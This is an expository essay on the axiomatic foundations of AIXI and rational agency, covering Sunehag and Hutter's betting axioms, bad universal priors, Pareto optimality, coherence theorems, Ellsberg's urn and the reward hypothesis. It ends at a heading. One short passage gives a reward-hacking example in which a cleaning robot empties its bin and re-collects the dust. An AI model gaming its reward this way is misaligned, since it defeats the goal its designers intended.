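In the last step of their 2011 paper, Sunehag and Hutter close this gap by treating each policy as a bet whose outcome is the true environment. A policy π has a value V(π, ν) in each environment ν, and the list of these values is the bet. Over an unlimited lifetime, always pressing left is the bet (5, 5) and trying right once is the bet (10, 4.5), where the first number is the value in the generous environment.

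Changing from "always left" to "try right once" is therefore the bet (5, −0.5). If the generous environment has weight w, the expected reward of this bet is 5w − 0.5(1 − w), which gives the earlier threshold of 1/11 for trying the right button. For any finite class of environments, the theorem gives weights w(ν), and the agent chooses the policy that maximises

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

This sum is the policy's value in the mixture environment, so the agent is a Bayes-mixture agent. The mixture is itself an environment because none of its members responds to the agent's future plans, so their weighted average does not either.

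This derivation has two limitations. First, the axioms justify averaging across environments, but the definition of V(π, ν) already assumes averaging over chance outcomes within each one. Second, an agent's behaviour in a single task may show little about its weights. If the agent tries the right button, we learn only that its weight on the generous environment is at least 1/11. To find out that the weight is 0.7, we would need its answers to bets that the task may never offer.

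### Infinitely many environments

AIXI's class contains infinitely many environments, so each policy has an infinite list of values. The theorem depends on which infinite lists the agent has to judge. Appendix B of the 2015 article, which repeats most of this material from 2011, gives two main results. If the permitted bets are the lists that tend to zero, the agent's probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning the probability of any set of environments, even an infinite one, is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If all bounded lists are permitted, the theorem guarantees only *finite additivity*. Probabilities then add up for finitely many separate sets, but the probability of an infinite set can be greater than the sum of its members' probabilities.

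An extreme example is an agent that uses a *Banach limit*. If the rewards in a bet converge, the agent values the bet at their limit, and the Hahn–Banach theorem extends this rule to bets whose rewards do not converge. The agent accepts a bet that loses a million in each of the first billion environments and gains 0.01 in every other one. It assigns probability 0 to each environment but probability 1 to the whole class, so it is not a Bayes-mixture agent, which needs positive weights.

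As Sunehag and Hutter define it, this agent breaks their sure-profit axiom. It accepts every bet it values at zero or more. The bet (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is a sure profit, but the agent values it at its limit, which is zero, so it also accepts the opposite bet, which is a sure loss.

One can repair the example with a non-principal ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of environments into "large" and "small" ones. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and all finite sets are small. Suppose an agent accepts a bet exactly when the set of environments where the bet does not lose is large. This agent satisfies all the strict axioms. For example, if it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum, because the sum cannot lose where neither bet loses. The agent also gives every individual environment probability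 zero.

The same agent is a counterexample to the theorem for lists that tend to zero. It still satisfies the axioms when it considers only those lists, but no distribution represents it. Suppose one did, and gave some environment a positive probability. Consider a bet that gains 1 in that environment and loses in every other one, with the losses shrinking to zero. If the losses are small enough, the bet has a positive expected reward, but the agent rejects it because the bet loses in every environment but one.

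The proof fails because it requires the set of acceptable bets to have an interior. With finitely many outcomes, every sure profit lies in that interior. With infinitely many, (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is a sure profit, but some bets arbitrarily close to it make a loss on outcomes far down the list. The result holds if the set must also include its boundary, the closure condition Benavoli and colleagues use.

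Even with this repair, requiring lists to tend to zero suits reinforcement learning poorly. Always pressing the left button earns 5 in every environment where that button always pays 0.5, however late the environment comes in the list. Sunehag and Hutter concede in their companion paper that the restriction means lower stakes in environments with a high index, and call it "somewhat restrictive". If rewards lie between 0 and 1, policies produce bounded lists, for which the theorem does not guarantee a mixture.

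The paper offers two ways to recover countable additivity, one of which is to allow even more bets. For example, suppose the agent must judge every list whose k-th entry, divided by k, tends to zero. This includes all bounded lists and some that grow without limit. With the same closure condition, the probabilities are again countably additive, but they must fall fast enough for Σ k·pₖ to be finite. This allows probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but rules out probabilities proportional to 1/k², which would give some of the permitted bets an infinite expected reward.

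The other way is to require *monotone* decisions. If we shorten a bounded bet by replacing all rewards after the j-th with zero, then from some j onwards the agent must make the same decision about the shortened bet as about the full one. The Banach-limit agent fails this test because it rejects a bet that loses 1 in every environment but finds every shortened version acceptable. Each shortened version has limit zero.

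Read literally, the condition excludes every Bayes-mixture agent with an infinite class of environments, although these are the agents it is meant to describe. For example, an agent with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … never settles on whether to accept the bet (−1, 3, −3, 3, −3, …). The expected rewards of the shortened bets are −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, 1/16, …, so the agent alternately rejects and accepts them. A similar bet exists for any agent that gives positive probability to infinitely many environments.

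A proposition just before the definition gives a better condition, which is that the expected rewards of the shortened bets must converge to that of the full bet. Here they converge to zero, as they should. This condition does guarantee countable additivity, but it concerns the expected rewards behind the agent's decisions, not the decisions themselves. Getting AIXI's mixture over an infinite class therefore requires adding an assumption of this kind to the four axioms.

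### Expected reward and relative reward

The weights also depend on how one measures reward. In their 2011 paper, Sunehag and Hutter divide a policy's value in an environment, V(π, ν), by V*(ν), the best value any policy can achieve there. They use this ratio, called the policy's relative reward, because the paper assumes a finite total reward without discounting. The reward still to come then shrinks to zero under every policy, so differences in value would eventually vanish even between good and bad policies.

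If one sets p(ν) = w(ν)V*(ν), then

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = Σ p(ν) V(π, ν)/V*(ν).

An agent that maximises expected reward with weights w therefore makes the same initial choice as one that maximises expected relative reward with weights p. In the button example, the best values are 10 in the generous environment and 5 in the barren one. If the first agent gives the generous environment probability 0.1, the matching weights for relative reward are in the ratio 0.1 × 10 to 0.9 × 5. The second agent then gives that environment a probability of about 0.18, and both agents try the right button.

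The two criteria can favor different policies even when the probabilities are the same. If both agents give the generous environment probability 0.1, trying the right button has an expected reward of 5.05, against 5 for always pressing left. Its expected relative reward is 0.91, against 0.95 for always pressing left, so the second agent presses left. The strict axioms yield a unique distribution only because Sunehag and Hutter fix the scale of reward in advance. Someone who saw only an agent's choice of policy could not tell whether it gave the generous environment probability 0.1 and maximized expected reward, or gave it probability 0.18 and maximized expected relative reward.

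The two agents may also stop matching as they learn. Conditioning preserves the relative weights of the environments an agent has not ruled out, but the best reward still available may change by a different factor in each of them. If it does, p is no longer proportional to w times the best value.

### What the axioms leave open

The discount factor γ is part of the definition of value, so the designer must choose it before the axioms apply. In the button example, the agent tries the right button if its weight on the generous environment exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is 1/3 for γ = 0.5, 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. An agent with a weight of 0.05 therefore tries the right button if γ = 0.99 but not if γ = 0.9.

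The class of environments and their weights also have to be chosen. In their companion paper, Sunehag and Hutter use a separate principle for each. A principle of computability sets the class to all computable environments. A principle of indifference sets the weights. If the agent has no reason to favour either of two alternatives, it must accept any bet on them whose two rewards add up to more than zero. This requirement gives the two alternatives equal probability.

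The weights that indifference gives depend on how one describes the alternatives. In the paper's example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the description first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit has 1/4. If each object has its own letter, all three have probability 1/3.

For AIXI, the description is a program on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. Indifference between 0 and 1 for each bit gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. But the choice of machine affects which programs are short. Another universal machine can run the same programs after reading an interpreter, and a 100-bit interpreter lowers a program's weight by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰.

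*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AIXI's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. The paper limits its optimality claim to this prior, under which no other agent has a higher expected reward. First principles may support a preference for short programs, but they don't determine which universal Turing machine to use.

### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

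If the task is only to predict a computable sequence, the choice of machine matters little, because changing it alters the bound on the number of wrong predictions by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. It constructs priors that give every environment in AIXI's class positive weight but make AIXI behave absurdly.

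The *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares about only its first m steps. Despite its name, it does not come from the principle of indifference above. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a machine that reads m extra bits before each ordinary program. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at that step before it passes the agent's choice to the program. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the program receives each possible sequence of actions with equal probability. Every policy is therefore optimal, because the agent's actions don't affect the rewards it expects. Learning does not help, because each step has its own independent swap. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than m bits.

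The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π that one chooses. Starting from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero forever. They then define the new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is small. The weights in a universal prior may add up to less than 1.

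As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Values range from 0 to 1, and if the agent departs from π, its value is 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.0099 for ε = 0.01. With that ε, the agent follows π as long as π has a value above 0.01 in the original mixture.

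For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets exactly one bit in three right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. It avoids this mistake if it maximizes only the next reward, because possible future losses then don't affect its choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case where AIXI fails to learn to act optimally.

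Allowing only machines that can imitate a standard reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short interpreters would not exclude all such priors. The dogmatic prior's machine can run the reference machine's programs with only about −log₂ ε extra bits, or 7 bits when ε = 0.01. The extra length the reference machine needs to run the new machine's programs depends mainly on the complexity of π and ε, so it is small for a policy such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter note that the requirement also moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. They describe how Markus Müller (2010) tried to find a natural machine by studying how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the stationary distribution over machines that he looked for does not exist.

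The result is stronger if the agent cares about only finitely many steps. For every policy that does not randomise, some universal prior makes its actions the only optimal ones throughout those steps. A strictly rational agent with that prior would follow the policy exactly, so the axioms cannot rule out any one such policy in a single task, even if it looks foolish. They can still rule out inconsistent responses to different bets.

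Leike and Hutter similarly conclude that a policy's *Legg–Hutter intelligence* depends on the choice of prior. This measure is the policy's average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's prior. But another universal prior can put nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever if it takes any other. Under that prior, AIXI scores close to 0, and every policy with a different first action scores close to 1.

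### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which might be a merit that does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small class of environments, this criterion can exclude bad policies. If the class contains only the generous and barren environments, always pressing right is not Pareto optimal, because its values are (10, 0) and trying right once has values (10, 4.5).

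However, Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal, so some policy π̃ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must take different actions after some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and reward 0 forever if it does not. π does better than π̃ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

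In the button example, "always right" and "try right once" both start by pressing right, and they differ only if that press gives no reward. The buddy environment for "always right" gives a reward of 0 for the first press. If the second press is also on the right, it gives 1 from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 from then on. In this environment, the value of "always right" is 9 and that of "try right once" is 0.

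Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose their actions at random. A designer cannot fix the criterion just by removing complicated environments from the class, because each buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states.

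## Is an agent irrational if it breaks the strict axioms?

Under the strict axioms, an agent can hold almost any beliefs, but it cannot decline both sides of a bet, or accept two bets separately but refuse them as a pair. Philosophers and economists often defend such rules by arguing that an agent that breaks them can end up with less than it could have had for certain. This argument is much stronger for some axioms than for others. It also assumes that reward measures what the agent or its designer cares about.

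### Must an agent have a view on every bet?

Sunehag and Hutter defend completeness by saying the agent must always choose at least one of accepting and rejecting. This is true of behaviour, since an agent that doesn't take a bet has declined it. But if "rejectable" only means the agent may decline, the symmetry axiom becomes very demanding. An agent that may decline to buy a rain ticket at 0.3 must then be willing to sell one at 0.3, although it could decline to sell as well.

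One could instead read "rejectable" as "no better than not betting". Symmetry is then easier to accept, because reversing a bet also reverses how it compares with not betting. But completeness then requires that the agent can compare every bet with not betting, and the need to act doesn't show that it can. On either reading, the two axioms together imply that, for every bet, the agent must accept the bet or its opposite.

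In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as a norm. He showed that without it there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But the function may also rank two lotteries between which the agent has no preference, and other functions that fit equally well may rank them the other way. An agent that maximises one of these functions never acts against its preferences, but an observer would credit it with preferences it doesn't have.

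The economist Truman Bewley dropped the completeness axiom for cases with unknown probabilities in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). His agent has a set of distributions and prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. When the agent has no preference, it keeps what it has, so it can always choose what to do even though it doesn't have a preference about every bet.

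### The dispute over coherence theorems

In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that breaks the strict axioms must be harming itself somewhere. If we cannot describe its choices as maximising expected utility, he claimed, it must follow a *dominated* strategy in some situation, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He cited a family of "coherence theorems" that he took to support this conclusion.

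*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

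The complete class theorem assumes completeness. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* objects that critics wrongly treat the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the main coherence theorem. This is a fair point about the essay, but relying on the complete class theorem instead doesn't remove the assumption. In AIXI's setting, requiring an agent to avoid dominated policies also excludes nothing in a single task, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

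An argument for completeness has to show that incomplete preferences themselves lead to losses. The usual argument is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. For example, an agent whose probabilities of rain range from 0.2 to 0.4 has no preference between a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and a sure 0.30, or between the ticket and a sure 0.29. If it trades 0.30 for the ticket and then the ticket for 0.29, it loses 0.01.

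An agent that was indifferent between the ticket and 0.30 would avoid this loss, because it would prefer the ticket to 0.29. Indifference disappears when one option becomes slightly better or worse. An agent with what Thornley calls a "preferential gap" may still have no preference after such a change. He gives the example of someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

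The trades in this pump are all optional, so the agent can protect itself by refusing some of them. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up 0.30 for the ticket, the agent refuses 0.29 and keeps the ticket. This refusal doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the ticket and 0.29.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Without foresight, the agent might find that every remaining option is worse than the one it gave up. Thornley would blame this on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

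One critic answered that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no cycle of moves can make it pay a positive total, its preferences cannot be cyclic. But an agent that can name a price for every move already has complete preferences, as the critic acknowledged. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that the argument needs completeness as a premise, but they still disagreed about whether earlier authors were wrong to leave it unstated.

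The philosopher Johan Gustafsson attempts a fuller defence of completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he claims to have compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. His argument for completeness uses the kind of optional trade that Thornley's policy blocks. His arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent that rejects it.

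In Sunehag and Hutter's system, the dispute is narrower. Every outcome has a numerical reward, and any two numbers can be compared, so an agent's preferences cannot have a gap like the one between the egg and the album. They can have gaps only because the agent is unsure of the probabilities. A defender of the strict axioms therefore only has to show that the agent should settle on one probability distribution.

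Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that satisfying the axioms is not always rational. Without enough information, they say, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and admitting this can be more rational than pretending to have a prior. They think a rational agent needs both consistent beliefs and reasons for them, and sometimes has to give up some of one for the other.

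Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses and another has never been tossed. A strict agent may well price a ticket on heads at 0.5 for both, despite the difference in evidence. A Bayesian can reply that the difference affects how the agent learns. Ten heads in a row would barely change its price for the first coin but could greatly change its price for the second. So one distribution can record how much the agent knows. But the agent still needs a prior over the possible biases of the second coin, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler would ask what justifies that prior.

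They add that Savage's axioms are more convincing for naturally given states, such as tomorrow's weather, than for states that a theorist constructs. This objection applies to the derivation of AIXI, whose states are whole environments. If an agent never presses the right button, none of its rewards can depend on whether that button is generous, so nobody could settle a bet on the button. The strict axioms still require the agent to have an opinion on such a bet. Sunehag and Hutter want an agent that can respond to any reward scheme, which is a good reason for it to have many opinions, but not this one, because no reward scheme could settle the bet.

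### Does refusing to buy commit an agent to sell?

Ramsey and de Finetti's Dutch book argument is the traditional support for symmetry and convexity. In the earlier weather example, the sure loss shows that the agent's prices are irrational only if we assume that an agent will take either side of a bet at its stated price, and that bets it finds acceptable separately are also acceptable together. Sunehag and Hutter's symmetry and convexity axioms make very similar assumptions.

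The philosopher Frederic Schick rejected the assumption about combinations in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). An agent may find each bet fair by itself without finding the whole package fair. In the weather example, an agent that has bought the tickets on sun and on cloud can see that selling the ticket on "sun or cloud" for 0.5 would guarantee a loss. It can refuse to sell, because its price was for that ticket alone.

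Sunehag and Hutter's linear scale of reward only partly answers this objection, because one bet can still cancel the uncertainty of another. The agent that gives rain a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 pays at most 0.2 for a ticket on rain and at most 0.6 for a ticket on dry weather. These prices add up to 0.8, but the agent will pay up to 1 for both tickets together, because one of them is certain to win.

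This agent breaks no rule about combining acceptable bets, and nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It accepts a bet only if the expected reward is at least zero under every distribution in its set. The sum of any bets it accepts therefore also has an expected reward of at least zero under every distribution, so it cannot be a sure loss, which would have a negative expected reward. The agent can thus refuse both to buy and to sell at 0.3 without exposing itself to a Dutch book.

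The agent can still miss a sure profit. Suppose someone offers to sell it a rain ticket for 0.25 and, separately, to buy one from it for 0.35. The agent refuses to buy because the probability of rain might be only 0.2, and it refuses to sell because the probability might be 0.4. Accepting both offers would have earned it 0.1 whatever the weather. A strictly rational agent always accepts at least one of them, because it buys if its probability of rain is above 0.25 and sells if it is below 0.35.

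Adam Elga uses a similar pair of bets in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) to argue that a rational agent must have precise probabilities. The argument is especially strong in reinforcement learning, where missing a reward of 0.1 lowers the total reward by as much as losing 0.1.

The usual reply is that the agent would accept the two trades as a package, so if it knows that both offers are coming, it can plan to take both. Thornley's policy also stops the agent from refusing both trades. If the agent refuses the first, it has turned down a sure 0.1, so the policy doesn't allow it to end up with nothing and it must take the second. Elga objects to solutions of this kind because they make the agent's choice depend on a past refusal. The agent must take the second trade if it has refused the first, although it could have refused the second if nobody had offered it the first.

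Whether rationality requires symmetry therefore depends largely on whether an agent may take its own past choices into account. In Sunehag and Hutter's framework, an agent can't do so from one bet to the next, because it is a fixed pair of sets, and whether a bet belongs to a set doesn't depend on earlier offers. To describe an agent that does take its past choices into account, one has to treat the entire sequence of offers as a single choice.

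The 2015 article also weakens the case for its own convexity axiom. Sunehag and Hutter defend their looser axioms by noting that the agent does not accept several bets at a time, so finding both sides of a bet acceptable need not lead to a sure loss. If that defence works, it also removes much of the reason for requiring the sum of acceptable bets to be acceptable.

### Ellsberg's urn

In their first paper, Sunehag and Hutter cite work by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg as evidence that expected utility theory doesn't describe people adequately. They think the theory works better as a norm, or as a design principle for artificial intelligence. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg also doubted that the theory was adequate as a norm.

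He imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of the four bets below pays 1 if it wins. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: black | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 0 | 2/3 |
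| III: red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. If they were maximising expected reward, the first preference would require b < 1/3, and the second would require 2/3 > 1 − b, which means b > 1/3. No single distribution fits both choices. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, because every bet has the same two prizes, and the inequalities stay the same however much better the larger prize is.

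The worst-case rule does fit, because it compares the lowest expected rewards, so an agent following it chooses I over II and IV over III. The optimistic rule compares the highest expected rewards and leads to the opposite choice in both cases.

Sunehag and Hutter's framework excludes the common choices even before the axioms are applied, because it defines a preference for x over y in terms of the difference x − y. Bet I minus bet II is (1, −1, 0), and so is bet III minus bet IV, which means that anyone who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV. The definition therefore assumes that a reward shared by two options, such as the payment of 1 for yellow in bets III and IV, cannot affect the choice between them. Savage made this assumption an explicit axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, and Ellsberg meant his example to challenge it.

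The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended the principle with a coin toss in his 1961 comment on Ellsberg's paper. Suppose plan A gives bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, while plan B gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who makes the common choices prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet both plans win with probability 1/2 whatever colour of ball is drawn. If the ball is red, for example, plan A wins only on heads and plan B only on tails.

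An Ellsberg chooser can reply that bets II and III are each unattractive because their odds are unknown, but that combining them with a coin toss makes the overall odds known. They can then be indifferent between the plans while disliking each part of plan B. But if they choose plan B, they will want to exchange their bet as soon as the coin lands. Raiffa's argument therefore bears less on their initial choice than on whether they can stick to it.

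Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein make this kind of instability their main objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argue that if the common choices are rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying attention to sunk costs or avoiding free information.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates the problem with information. An agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses bet IV over bet III. Suppose someone offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. Both bets win if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, bet III wins on red and bet IV wins on black. Conditioning each distribution on "not yellow" gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3, so the agent then chooses bet III.

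If the agent accepts the information, it therefore ends up with the same winning colours as bet III, whose lowest expected reward is 1/3. Without the information, it takes bet IV, whose lowest expected reward is 2/3. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1/3 in reward to remain ignorant. An agent that maximises expected reward under a single distribution, and updates it by conditioning, never needs to give up reward to avoid information, since it can always ignore what it learns and choose as before.

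Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the common choices as a misplaced habit. In everyday life, the person offering a bet may know more than we do or may have rigged the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. People then apply the same habit to an urn that nobody has manipulated.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that the agent refuses the information because it foresees that the information would make it change its choice, not because it dislikes information for its own sake. If it could commit itself to bet IV, it would have no reason to refuse. On this view, the agent pays up to 1/3 for commitment.

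A reinforcement learning agent could make such a commitment by choosing a policy at the start and following it whatever happens. But if the agent reapplies the worst-case rule after learning that the ball isn't yellow, it will prefer bet III. A Bayes-mixture agent with consistent discounting doesn't have this conflict because it never wants to depart from its original plan. This consistency over time is a considerable practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the Ellsberg chooser was wrong to prefer bet IV in a single choice.

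### Where does the reward come from?

The axiom on sure profits is the least controversial of the four. If a bet gives a positive reward in every outcome, an agent that cares only about reward has no reason to refuse it. But if the reward is badly chosen, following the axiom can lead to behavior the designer doesn't want. A cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dust can make a sure profit by emptying its bin on the floor and picking the dust up again.

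Sunehag and Hutter assume that someone has already expressed the agent's goal as a reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences make this true.

If preferences over probability distributions over finite histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), every history has a utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it produces. But this reward might depend on everything that happened before, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past.

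To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. Suppose the agent prefers history A to history B. If the same step t comes before both of them, the axiom requires the difference between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Since the agent has only preferences to begin with, the axiom expresses this as indifference between two lotteries:

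- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

For example, let A have utility 10 and B have utility 4, and let γ(t) be 1/2. If t gives no reward, it reduces these utilities to 5 and 2. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 4 = 14/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 14/3. A reward for t would add the same amount to both.

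Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed before it. Sunehag and Hutter's geometric discounting is the special case in which γ(t) is the same for every step.

Some reasonable-looking goals break these axioms. Suppose an autonomous taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget. Plan A is slow but stays within the budget, and plan B is fast but exceeds it, so plan A is better. Now replace each plan with a 50% chance of that plan and a 50% chance of a third plan that uses very little energy. Both combinations may stay within the budget, in which case the one with plan B is better because it is faster. This reverses the original preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

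Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty for a variable total is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Its best choice then depends on an earlier reward. Bowling and colleagues note that including the earlier reward in the description of the current state can repair this case. That change would not remove the conflict with independence in the taxi example.

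Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether rationality requires a fixed discount factor. His first four axioms (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity) yield expected utility. The other three concern planning. The agent must be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it will never reach, and it must rank future plans the same way just before and just after an action. As n grows, the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another must approach that of following the first policy forever.

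The discount factor comes from comparing how the agent ranks future plans before and after an action. The two rankings must agree on lotteries over plans as well as on the plans themselves. Two utility scales that agree on all lotteries can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The utility before the action is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility after it:

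U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

Here the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and then follows policy Π. The constant R acts as a reward, and the multiplier Γ acts as a discount factor. The argument allows Γ to differ between actions and to be 1 or greater. The final axiom only requires future utility to be discounted in the long run.

Pitis describes a cliff with three parallel paths, where a walker can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. He gives seven possible routes utilities that seem reasonable and satisfy his axioms. But no fixed discount factor can reproduce these utilities in a Markov decision process with one state for each path. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit five of the routes give the other two routes values of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order.

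Earlier economists had derived a discount factor of at most 1 from similar axioms. They assumed that the agent assigns a bounded utility to every imaginable sequence of states and actions. If each repetition of an action multiplied the utility of what followed by more than 1, the utilities would grow without limit. Pitis replies that some of these sequences can never occur, and that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it plays the move e4 repeatedly. The same objection applies to the completeness axiom when it requires the agent to have preferences between bets that no task could offer.

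Pitis offers a partial defence of fixed discounting. For any fixed γ below 1, there are rewards that make the agent's best policy optimal and give that policy the correct utility. These rewards can still rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one. The solution also fits poorly with Sunehag and Hutter's method. An agent in an unknown environment could apply it to its mixture environment, but the rewards would then depend on the agent's prior, which Sunehag and Hutter derive from bets whose rewards are already fixed.

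The dispute over completeness affects both systems. Bowling and colleagues assume completeness directly, while Pitis assumes negative transitivity, which rules out preferential gaps. If someone prefers neither the egg with a dollar to the album nor the album to the egg alone, negative transitivity implies that they don't prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

### Coherence and success

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) uses the word "rational" in a quite different sense. It calls an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value in the environment where the agent is deployed, whether or not the agent could have known this. The *rational value loss* of any other action is how far its value falls below that of the best action, assuming optimal play afterwards. The paper then adds up the expected losses over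 an episode.

In the two-button example with two presses and no discounting, a strictly rational agent with a prior of 0.7 on the generous environment first tries the right button. If the environment is barren, the agent earns 0 from that press and can earn only 0.5 from the second, whereas pressing left twice would have earned 1. By Qian and colleagues' measure, its first action has a loss of 0.5. An agent that always presses right out of superstition has no loss if the environment is generous.

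When the best action is always available, the expected losses over an episode add up to the difference between the highest possible expected return and the one the policy achieves. In the generous environment, for example, pressing left twice has a loss of 0.5 on each press and earns 1 out of a possible 2. The total therefore measures performance. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its own beliefs even when its actions are objectively suboptimal. They choose the objective standard partly because the training of modern systems is often too opaque for anyone to examine what the agent believes.

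Qian and colleagues also criticise Sunehag and Hutter's axioms for excluding many common algorithms, such as ε-greedy agents. These agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε they explore by choosing at random. Sunehag and Hutter would call this exploration irrational if a random action looked worse than another by the agent's own standards. Qian and colleagues instead allow such an agent and measure how much value it loses by acting randomly.

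A coherent agent can fail badly without making an avoidable mistake. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, one action gives the maximum reward forever and the other gives the minimum. The agent doesn't know which is which, and its first choice is final. Two agents with opposite priors can both satisfy the strict axioms, yet one goes to heaven and the other to hell. In the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter concede that acting rationally does not prevent such a disaster, "since nothing can".

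## Which axiom is relaxed to allow optimism, and what follows?

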